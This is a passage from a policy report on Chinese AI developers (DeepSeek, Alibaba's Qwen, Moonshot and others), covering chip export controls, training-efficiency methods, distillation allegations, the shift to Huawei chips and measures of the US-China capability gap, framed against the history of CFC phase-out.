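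A cluster just below the threshold could still train a model like V3, but more slowly. If 757 chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's 2,048 did, they would need about five months for the same 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about two. The rule is a bigger obstacle to V4, which has 2.4 times as many parameters.

### How scarce chips shaped the design

Nvidia had made the H800 comply with the 2022 rules by slowing the connections between chips. Large models are spread over many chips, which must constantly exchange results, so slow connections make the chips spend more time waiting. DeepSeek's engineers had to reduce both the amount of calculation and the waiting.

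A "mixture of experts" reduces computation by dividing much of the model into many small networks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token. In each layer built this way, the model scores 256 experts on how well they suit the token and sends it to the best eight. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge, while each token takes about as much computation as it would in a far smaller model.

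This creates two problems. The first is that if most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. After every training step, DeepSeek therefore made overloaded experts less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely, until the load evened out. The second is that tokens have to travel to whichever chip holds the right expert, and the H800 is slow at sending data between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that sends one batch of data while the chips calculate on another, so most of the transfer time did not slow training.

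"Latent attention" saves memory when the model is running. To write the next word, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones, and for each it normally stores a key, which helps it judge whether the word is relevant, and a value, which holds the word's content. V3 stores one much shorter list of numbers, $c$, and rebuilds both from it:

$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k = W_{k}\,c, \qquad v = W_{v}\,c$$

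Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the word, $k$ and $v$ are the key and value, and each $W$ is a table of numbers learned in training. V3 also keeps a small extra key that records the word's position. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this method cuts the stored data by up to 93.3%. At that rate, a conversation that would have filled 15 of an H800's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about one. The saving matters more as models read longer texts. V3 could handle 128,000 tokens at once, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model built for a million.

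DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, while many developers used 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and an H800 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Rounding errors can build up over weeks of training, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. The US licence threshold does not account for this saving, because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP. A developer that trains in 8-bit can therefore do roughly twice as much work below the threshold as one that trains in 16-bit.

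Other developers had used mixtures of experts before the chip controls, and DeepSeek would probably have used them without the controls. Its work to keep slow connections between chips from delaying training is more clearly a response to the H800. None of these methods removes the need for chips. V3 still took about as much computing as the standard formulas predict for its design, and a company with the same methods and more chips could train a better model.

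### The dispute over distillation

Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3. The dispute is about Chinese companies training on the answers of American models without permission. Anthropic and most other leading American developers forbid this, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence against DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, and published counts of their exchanges with Claude (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude*, 2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of nearly 29 million exchanges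 with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI then published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory that names six companies. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy and says they have used it since at least late 2024. It alleges that DeepSeek used distillation to train both V3 and R1.

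| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | In the US advisory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | yes |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | yes |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | yes |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | yes |
| StepFun | no count | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no count | yes |

80,000 Hours cites a much higher figure from Anthropic for Alibaba, over 151 million messages in three months. The two figures may cover different periods or measure different things.

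The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not answered OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote in February, and Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment in June. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. The most detailed reply came from Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He is quoted in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the *Global Times*. He said the whole industry uses distillation and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that companies can legitimately distill their own models, so the method's wide use does not answer the complaint about consent.

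There is little independent evidence. The counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February allegations to argue for export controls. The security agencies have their own sources, but they presumably relied partly on American developers for information about what happened on the developers' systems.

It is also hard to tell from the counts how much distillation helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three companies in February. If each exchange had contained 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the text it used to pretrain V3. But developers use far less data to refine a model than to pretrain it, so even a small, well-chosen set of answers could improve the model. The case against Alibaba and MiniMax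 looks stronger than the case against DeepSeek, at least for Claude.

80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone, whereas the real gap is about six and a half months. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, the same effect as giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. These estimates are plausible, but efficiency methods like DeepSeek's would also narrow the gap, as would any chips the researchers failed to count.

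DeepSeek's progress since American companies strengthened their defences may be better evidence of whether it relied on their models. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is having difficulty because American models hide more of their reasoning. If the report is right, DeepSeek had probably relied on those models to some extent.

How much Chinese developers learn from American models matters for common limits. A CFC newcomer could expand whether or not the established producers cut their output. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, a pause in America would slow them too, and 80,000 Hours therefore argues that the US has room to slow down. The argument works for a short pause but is weaker for a long one. DeepSeek would still have its chips and methods, so it could catch up with the paused American developers and pass them, though later than it would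 have otherwise.

### The move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek kept trying to train a model on Huawei chips after failing to do so in 2025. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between the two companies. DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips can do the work.

DeepSeek has had the most success with Huawei chips in running finished models. V4 supported the chips from the start, and DeepSeek has since made them much faster. The Ascend 950DT has only 17% of the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's GB200, but after software updates in late November it generates text at about 30% of the GB200's rate, according to DeepSeek figures in TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Text generation depends largely on how fast a chip can read its memory, which is the Huawei chip's strength. Pretraining depends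 mostly on calculation speed, so these gains won't carry over to it.

There has been some progress in training models on Huawei chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the full V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But post-training is still an easier test than pretraining. It took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, although developers now devote more computing to it. Huawei also claims that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version of V4 (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*).

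The real test will be V5, which would be the first major DeepSeek model pretrained on Huawei hardware. In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited industry sources who said that DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the training to take place in 2027.

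Software may be as big an obstacle as speed. Most AI engineers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has a poor reputation. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026) mentions a Huawei researcher who said CANN made the chips difficult and unstable to use. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them convert their code. On 30 September DeepSeek released tools that use the same commands as its Nvidia versions, so programmers have less to relearn, but the two main new ones run only on the Ascend 950 series. Shan and Patel, however, consider Huawei's system already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

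### The US removal order and the Chinese state

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their computer systems and stop buying them. It made the order public on 19 October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The order exempts national security systems, which other officials regulate. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already restricted DeepSeek on government devices.

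DHS was mainly worried about data, because DeepSeek's own service stores users' information in China, where the government can demand it. An agency that ran a downloaded copy of V4 on its own computers would avoid most of that risk, but DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns apply to American models too, and that the order names no other Chinese model.

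The order also covers other companies' goods that contain the excluded product, as the ozone treaty's trade rules do. But like the chip controls, it offers DeepSeek nothing in return for accepting limits, and it still lets private customers use the models.

The Chinese state holds a small stake in DeepSeek through its national AI investment fund, which put in about $150 million in June, roughly 2% of the money raised and 0.3% of the company's value. Mint's sources said the fund had planned to invest much more and at one point to lead the round. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, it was the only outside investor to receive voting rights and the freedom to sell within five years. The stake is too small to outvote Liang, so it probably matters more as a channel of influence than for its votes.

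Clearer signs of state influence involve chips. Beijing encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips and told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed its sale. DeepSeek may have wanted to switch anyway, since American rules could cut off its supply at any time. The US advisory also alleges that Chinese companies distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", but the government could have known about the distillation without directing it. Beijing can probably stop DeepSeek from doing something, but there is little evidence that it decides which models the company builds.

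Buying out DeepSeek would be harder than buying out a CFC plant, whose owner mainly stood to lose profits. Liang told investors that he puts basic research and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match human thinking) ahead of short-term profit. He firmly controls the company and recently added $3 billion of his own money. Compensation for lost profits would not give him what he says he wants, and Beijing might refuse to let him accept it.

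## Alibaba's Qwen team

Alibaba has more to lose abroad than DeepSeek. DeepSeek is a private company that one man controls, and it does little except build models. Alibaba is a large retailer and cloud provider with shareholders, customers and data centres outside China, and the team that builds its Qwen models is a small part of the business. Alibaba is the Chinese developer most like DuPont, for which CFCs were one product among many.

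### What Alibaba owns

Alibaba runs the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, as well as AliExpress, which sells abroad. Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power and had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Alibaba cites. A subsidiary called T-Head designs chips. In the second quarter of 2026 Alibaba combined T-Head with the cloud business and put the Qwen researchers in another unit, together with the Qwen app. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives these figures for April to June:

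| Unit | Revenue (billion yuan) | Adjusted profit or loss (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 205.9 | 39.7 |
| Cloud and chips | 48.4 | 5.6 |
| AI labs and applications, including Qwen | 3.3 | −13.9 |
| Other businesses | 28.8 | −3.3 |

The units sell to one another, so their revenues add up to more than the company's total of 269 billion yuan ($39.6 billion).

Qwen's unit brought in 1.2% of Alibaba's revenue and lost about four times what it brought in. Alibaba covered the losses with money from online shopping. If Alibaba closed the unit, the company's profits would rise at first, whereas a CFC maker that closed a plant lost income immediately.

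That understates what Alibaba has at stake, because the company uses the models to sell computing power. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has told investors that stronger models make its other cloud products more attractive, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* (2026). Revenue from AI-related products reached 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, 6.6% of Alibaba's total. The whole cloud and chip unit made up 22%, and its revenue had grown by 53% in a year. Between 1% and 22% of Alibaba's revenue is therefore at stake, depending on what one counts.

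Alibaba's spending is a better guide to how much it values AI. It promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and by November 2025 Wu was calling the plan a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. By then Alibaba had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in four quarters. In just the two quarters from April to September 2026, its capital spending was 118 billion yuan, most of it presumably for the same purpose.

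That is about $17.5 billion, more than three times what donors had paid into the Multilateral Fund by November 2023. The $150 million that the fund approved for closing China's CFC production would cover less than two days of that spending. A fund of that size could not pay Alibaba enough to give up AI.

In September Alibaba Cloud also announced its first data-centre regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, and more capacity in Malaysia, Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, according to IT Masters Mag's *Alibaba presenta Zhenwu V900*. US chip controls cover these sites too, so Alibaba will have to obtain licensed chips, use less powerful ones or install its own.

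### The in-house chips

On 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released its rule on rented computing power, Wu told investors that Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen on in-house chips. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max that week, so he probably meant Qwen4.5 or Qwen5. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects those models to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of its current flagship.

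T-Head's newest chip, the Zhenwu V900, is not due to enter mass production until early 2027, so any training under way in November must have used its predecessor, the M890, which came out in May, or older chips or early samples. Wu also said that in-house computing would "gradually" take over training and other work, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), which suggests that the change is incomplete. It is unclear whether the chips are doing the whole pretraining run or only part of the work, as when a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's V4.

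Outsiders know little about how good the chips are. Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, with three times the performance of the M890. But Alibaba has not published the chip's calculation speed, manufacturer, manufacturing process or power use (Tom's Hardware, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, 2026). Without the speed, outsiders cannot calculate the chip's TPP or compare it with an H100. Alibaba has said that the V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with other chips at 1,200 gigabytes a second, about half the speed Huawei plans for its Ascend 960PR, due in late 2027.

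The best evidence that T-Head's chips work is the number it has shipped, which reached 470,000 by February 2026 and more than 560,000 by May. Alibaba counts over 650 outside customers, who use the chips through its cloud. These are the company's own figures, and Chinese customers may be using the chips only because they cannot get Nvidia's. Over 60% of the chips shipped by February served outside customers, which left Alibaba fewer than 190,000 for itself. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so Alibaba is more likely to be limited by speed, software or connections between chips than by their number.

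More information about who makes T-Head's chips may come soon, because T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in November and a public prospectus would normally name or describe its main suppliers. The manufacturer matters because US rules could cut T-Head off from a foreign factory, while at a Chinese factory it would have to share scarce capacity with Huawei and others. Wu said in September that supply shortages were already limiting how fast Alibaba could expand.

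### From open weights to a closed flagship

Qwen became popular largely because Alibaba gave most of its models away. Alibaba (2026) calls Qwen the world's most widely used open-source family, with over a billion downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by January 2026. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times.

Alibaba usually did not publish the weights of its largest models. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025 with over a trillion parameters, was available only through Alibaba's own services, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights, which it did in August.

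Three months later Alibaba went back to its old policy. On 11 November it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only to subscribers, who paid between 39 and 312 yuan a month (about $6 to $47). OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, noted that Alibaba gave no parameter count, benchmark scores or plan to open the model. On 16 November Alibaba released the full model to anyone willing to pay by the token, but it did not publish the weights. It promised only that smaller open Qwen4 models would follow "soon", according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).

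The reasons seem to be commercial. OhmyNews argues that Alibaba wants to tie customers to a bundle of coding tools, office software and cloud services. Alibaba can also profit from hosting other companies' open models. Its managers said in August that they earned similar margins on their own models and other developers', and that a thriving open-source ecosystem helped their platform, according to a machine-translated summary of the earnings call in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

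A shared limit on publishing the weights of the most capable models would therefore have little effect on Alibaba at the moment, since it already withholds its best model. Foreign governments might find it an easy first request. But it would not undo the August release. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.8-Max scored 69.3 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and Qwen4-Max scored 75.7. If those scores are right, anyone with enough hardware can still run a model fairly close to Alibaba's flagship.

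Alibaba would find it much harder to accept a limit on training larger models. Wu says that the company is pursuing artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) and that Qwen models have made "meaningful" progress in improving themselves with little human involvement.

### Which outside pressures could work

Alibaba says large American institutions, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and BlackRock, dominate its shareholder base. If US authorities threatened its New York listing, those investors could lose money and might press Alibaba's managers to settle. But Alibaba does not need its New York listing to fund Qwen. It raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong in August, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*. Alibaba (2026) reported $72.8 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, which would last about three years at the rate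 it used up cash over the previous six months.

Shareholders do not necessarily want limits either. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 5% on the day it announced the V900 and its plans for larger models. Investors worry about the cost of AI, and Alibaba's shares have fallen by about 40% this year. Shareholders might therefore welcome a limit that all its competitors also had to follow, but they have no obvious reason to want one for Alibaba alone.

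Alibaba's international e-commerce business brought in 27.8 billion yuan in the June quarter, about 10% of revenue. Its "global wholesale" business brought in another 5%, though part of that is trade within China. Foreign governments can impose costs on these businesses. For example, the European Commission fined Alibaba €550 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

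Losing its overseas e-commerce business would hurt Alibaba less than the revenue suggests. AliExpress made an operating profit in the June quarter, but Alibaba's international e-commerce overall was still losing money in the September quarter. The trade loss avoided ($T$) in the participation condition depends on lost profits, including future ones, so a ban on AliExpress might add little to it in the short run. The overseas cloud business may matter more, because Alibaba wants it to grow and its customers pay for AI directly. Alibaba's results do not include the share of cloud revenue that comes from abroad. People who download open Qwen models pay Alibaba nothing, so it would lose influence but little money without them.

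On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing imposes no formal sanctions, but it bars Alibaba from Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, bars the Pentagon from buying its products through third parties. Alibaba sued. It said that it was losing backers in the United States and that lobbyists who had represented it for years could no longer do so. On 26 October a judge ordered the government not to deny contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba remains on the list while the case continues.

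Alibaba's lawsuit is good evidence that the company cares about its position in the United States, but the Pentagon's list is a poor tool for winning limits on AI. The Pentagon based the listing partly on Alibaba's ties to China's industry ministry. Alibaba replied that the ministry regulates every company in China, including American ones, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate", according to WTOP News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). If Alibaba is right, it could not get off the list by changing how it develops Qwen. Xiaomi, the phone maker, got off the list by suing. Beijing also responded to the list with export controls on ten American companies, so pressure on Alibaba can quickly become a dispute between governments.

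The Chinese government has the most direct control over Alibaba, because the company earns most of its money in China and must register its public AI services there. Foreign companies depend on the same regulators. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Apple needed the internet regulator's approval to launch its AI features on iPhones in China, where it is using models from Alibaba and Baidu. Chinese regulators could enforce a limit on Qwen that foreign governments could not, but only if Beijing wanted one.

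### Comparison with the refrigerator makers

China's refrigerator makers could keep their foreign customers by replacing the CFCs in their products. Alibaba could likewise change the version of Qwen it sells abroad to keep its customers there. For instance, European authorities might require safety tests before Alibaba could offer a model from its planned data centres in Finland and the Netherlands. Alibaba would probably comply if the tests were cheap, and it might use the same tests in China to avoid maintaining two versions.

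Foreign customers seem less likely to stop Alibaba from training a more capable model. A refrigerator maker had no use for CFCs once it had a good substitute, but a model that Alibaba could not sell in Europe would still be useful in Taobao, in its Chinese cloud business and in building the next model.

The refrigerator makers had their own ministry to argue for them in Beijing. Alibaba owns both its overseas shops and its AI labs, so its own managers would have to weigh one against the other. They currently use shopping profits to expand the labs. Alibaba might still support an agreement that protected its foreign business and also bound its American rivals, but no Chinese ministry is known to be arguing for one.

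## Moonshot AI and the wider group of Chinese developers

Investors fund Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with no shopping business or hedge fund to pay for its models. They recently valued it at about $50 billion, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August, and it plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, convinced many people that Chinese developers had caught up with American ones.

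### Kimi K3

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 1.75 times as many as DeepSeek's V4. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 2%. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the new design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as those of its predecessor, K2. Moonshot also says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing the low-level code that runs on its chips.

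Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Sol and Fable 5 overall. Moonshot's choice of tests helped K3, because 24 of the 35 measured vision or multi-step work with software tools, and none covered hacking or advanced mathematics. K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, when Epoch AI tested it on difficult maths problems.

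K3 did very well on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Developers there preferred it to every leading American model for building web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked K3 third in the world. Within a week, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.)

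Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, nearly four times what DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro and three-quarters of Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone can download K3's weights, but few have the hardware to run them. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips.

### How Moonshot obtained its computing power

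Most of what outsiders know about Moonshot's chips comes from unnamed sources and American officials. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarizes a report by The Information that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successors to the H100. No single Chinese cloud provider had enough of them, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two and improved the network connections between their data centres. It reportedly runs K3 largely on H20s. It stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch because it was running out of capacity.

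Chinese chips were not an easy alternative, because customers reportedly wait up to six months for the large Chinese-made servers that frontier models need.

In late July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, and had used other GB300 servers in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's models to build K3. According to Rambler's *Moonshot получила доступ к кластеру из 20 тысяч чипов Nvidia*, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba supplied Moonshot with a cluster of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips, which provided much of the computing power for its Kimi models. Alibaba said claims that it had supplied H200s were unfounded. These accounts are compatible if Moonshot trains on Blackwell chips and serves its customers on older ones.

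The most detailed evidence is in loan documents that Bloomberg obtained in November. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), they describe a contract for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimates is about 4.5 times the American rate. The servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner.

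If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covered only 256 chips, too few to matter much next to a cluster of 20,000. The price is more informative because, if the documents are accurate, a company that could get enough chips elsewhere would have had little reason to pay so much.

Moonshot was planning a much larger successor, K4, when the US restricted overseas rentals in November. Moonshot reportedly gave up its contract in Indonesia soon afterwards. The company has also enquired about European data centres, mainly to run its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

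### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It is K3 with more post-training, so its gains over K3 do not show that Moonshot can still pretrain a larger model. Moonshot ran its own tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks, and reported a score of 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

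K3.1 Pro is a rare case of a Chinese developer deliberately limiting what an open model can do. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push an open-weight model's offensive abilities to their limits. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The reduction is modest, and somebody with enough chips could perhaps train the missing skills back in. But Moonshot made it without payment, even though it slightly reduced the model's commercial appeal.

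### The other Chinese developers

China has many more developers than the three this report has covered in detail. Gul (2026) names fifteen in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* and says that dozens are producing competitive models. The table lists eleven of the best known. The weights column describes each company's usual practice, though individual models may differ.

| Developer | Owner and funding | Recent model or series | Weights | Main chip source |
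|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Start-up valued at about $50 billion | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Nvidia, through cloud providers |
| DeepSeek | Controlled by Liang Wenfeng; raised over $7.4 billion in 2026 | V4.1 Flash | Open | Nvidia, moving to Huawei |
| Alibaba | Listed retail and cloud company | Qwen4-Max | Closed flagship, smaller models open | Own chips and Nvidia |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tsinghua University spin-off, listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.4 | Mostly open | Rented Nvidia chips, some Huawei |
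| MiniMax | Start-up, listed in Hong Kong | M series | Mostly open | Unclear |
| StepFun | Start-up with private and state investors | Step series | Mostly open | Unclear |
| ByteDance | Private company, owner of TikTok | Doubao | Mostly closed | Nvidia, partly rented abroad |
| Tencent | Listed games and messaging company | Hy4 Preview | Mixed | Nvidia, partly rented from Oracle |
| Baidu | Listed search company | Ernie series | Mixed | Own Kunlun chips and others |
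| Xiaomi | Listed maker of phones and appliances | MiMo series | Mostly open | Unclear |
| Meituan | Listed food-delivery company | LongCat 2.0 | Mostly open | Chinese chips |

Several of these companies recently entered AI from other industries. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. The model reached OpenRouter's top three that month. These figures measure use, which is often high for cheap models, so they do not show that Xiaomi or Meituan is at the frontier.

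The Chinese developers outnumber the Western AI companies but are fewer than China's CFC producers were. Gul regards the American frontier as largely a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while China had at least 37 CFC and halon factories. But a factory's importance depended on its tonnage, and the Chinese government could calculate how much output it would eliminate by closing one. Nobody can calculate the effect of closing Xiaomi's AI team in the same way, because most of the team's importance lies in what it might build next.

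The Chinese companies are also poorer than their American rivals. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the Chinese figure, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Stanford researchers warn that the figures probably leave out much of China's state-backed funding. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 and that salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at American ones.

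80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much each year. Most of China's supply is American, and by the end of 2027 American chips should provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power through legal purchases, smuggling and rentals. This year, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under export limits. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes for the rest.

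### Why estimates of the gap differ

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models from 3% to nine months behind the best American ones. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap on different scales.

Stanford put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Its researchers have calculated earlier versions of this figure from Arena ratings, and they probably did so again. Arena converts people's choices between models into ratings, and the difference $d$ between two ratings gives the probability that people will prefer the higher-rated model:

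$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A percentage gap in Arena ratings depends on an arbitrary starting point, so it does not indicate how much less capable a model is. For example, Forkast reported that soon after K3's release, it had a rating of 1,679 for building web pages, while Claude Fable 5 had 1,631. The 48-point gap is 2.9% of Fable 5's rating, and it means that people should prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected preference would still be 57%, but the gap would shrink to 1.8%.

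A lag in months measures how long ago American developers had a model as good as the best Chinese one today. Epoch AI calculates it using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

The same gap can look different as a percentage, in points and in months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (many of them Chinese) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on this index, or four months, since January 2026. That is 5% of a frontier score of 160, roughly what Fable 5 scored. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The four- and seven-month figures differ partly because progress comes in jumps. A much stronger American model immediately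 widens the gap in points but does not change the date on which American developers passed the Chinese model's level.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. scaling01 estimated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind at launch on Artificial Analysis's index but 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Coding and multi-step computer work, at which K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch's includes the maths tests on which K3 did less well. The 5.3-month estimate used a preliminary Epoch score of 155.5. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists the score as 157.4 by November. The increase would shorten the estimated lag by a month or more if other models' scores have not changed much.

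Government testers also disagreed about DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI used some unpublished tests, on which V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested. V4 Pro nearly matched the top American models in maths but was weaker at abstract reasoning, software development and hacking. Both institutions answer to governments with an interest in the result. But CAISI's result is worth taking seriously because developers cannot train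 their models for tests they have never seen.

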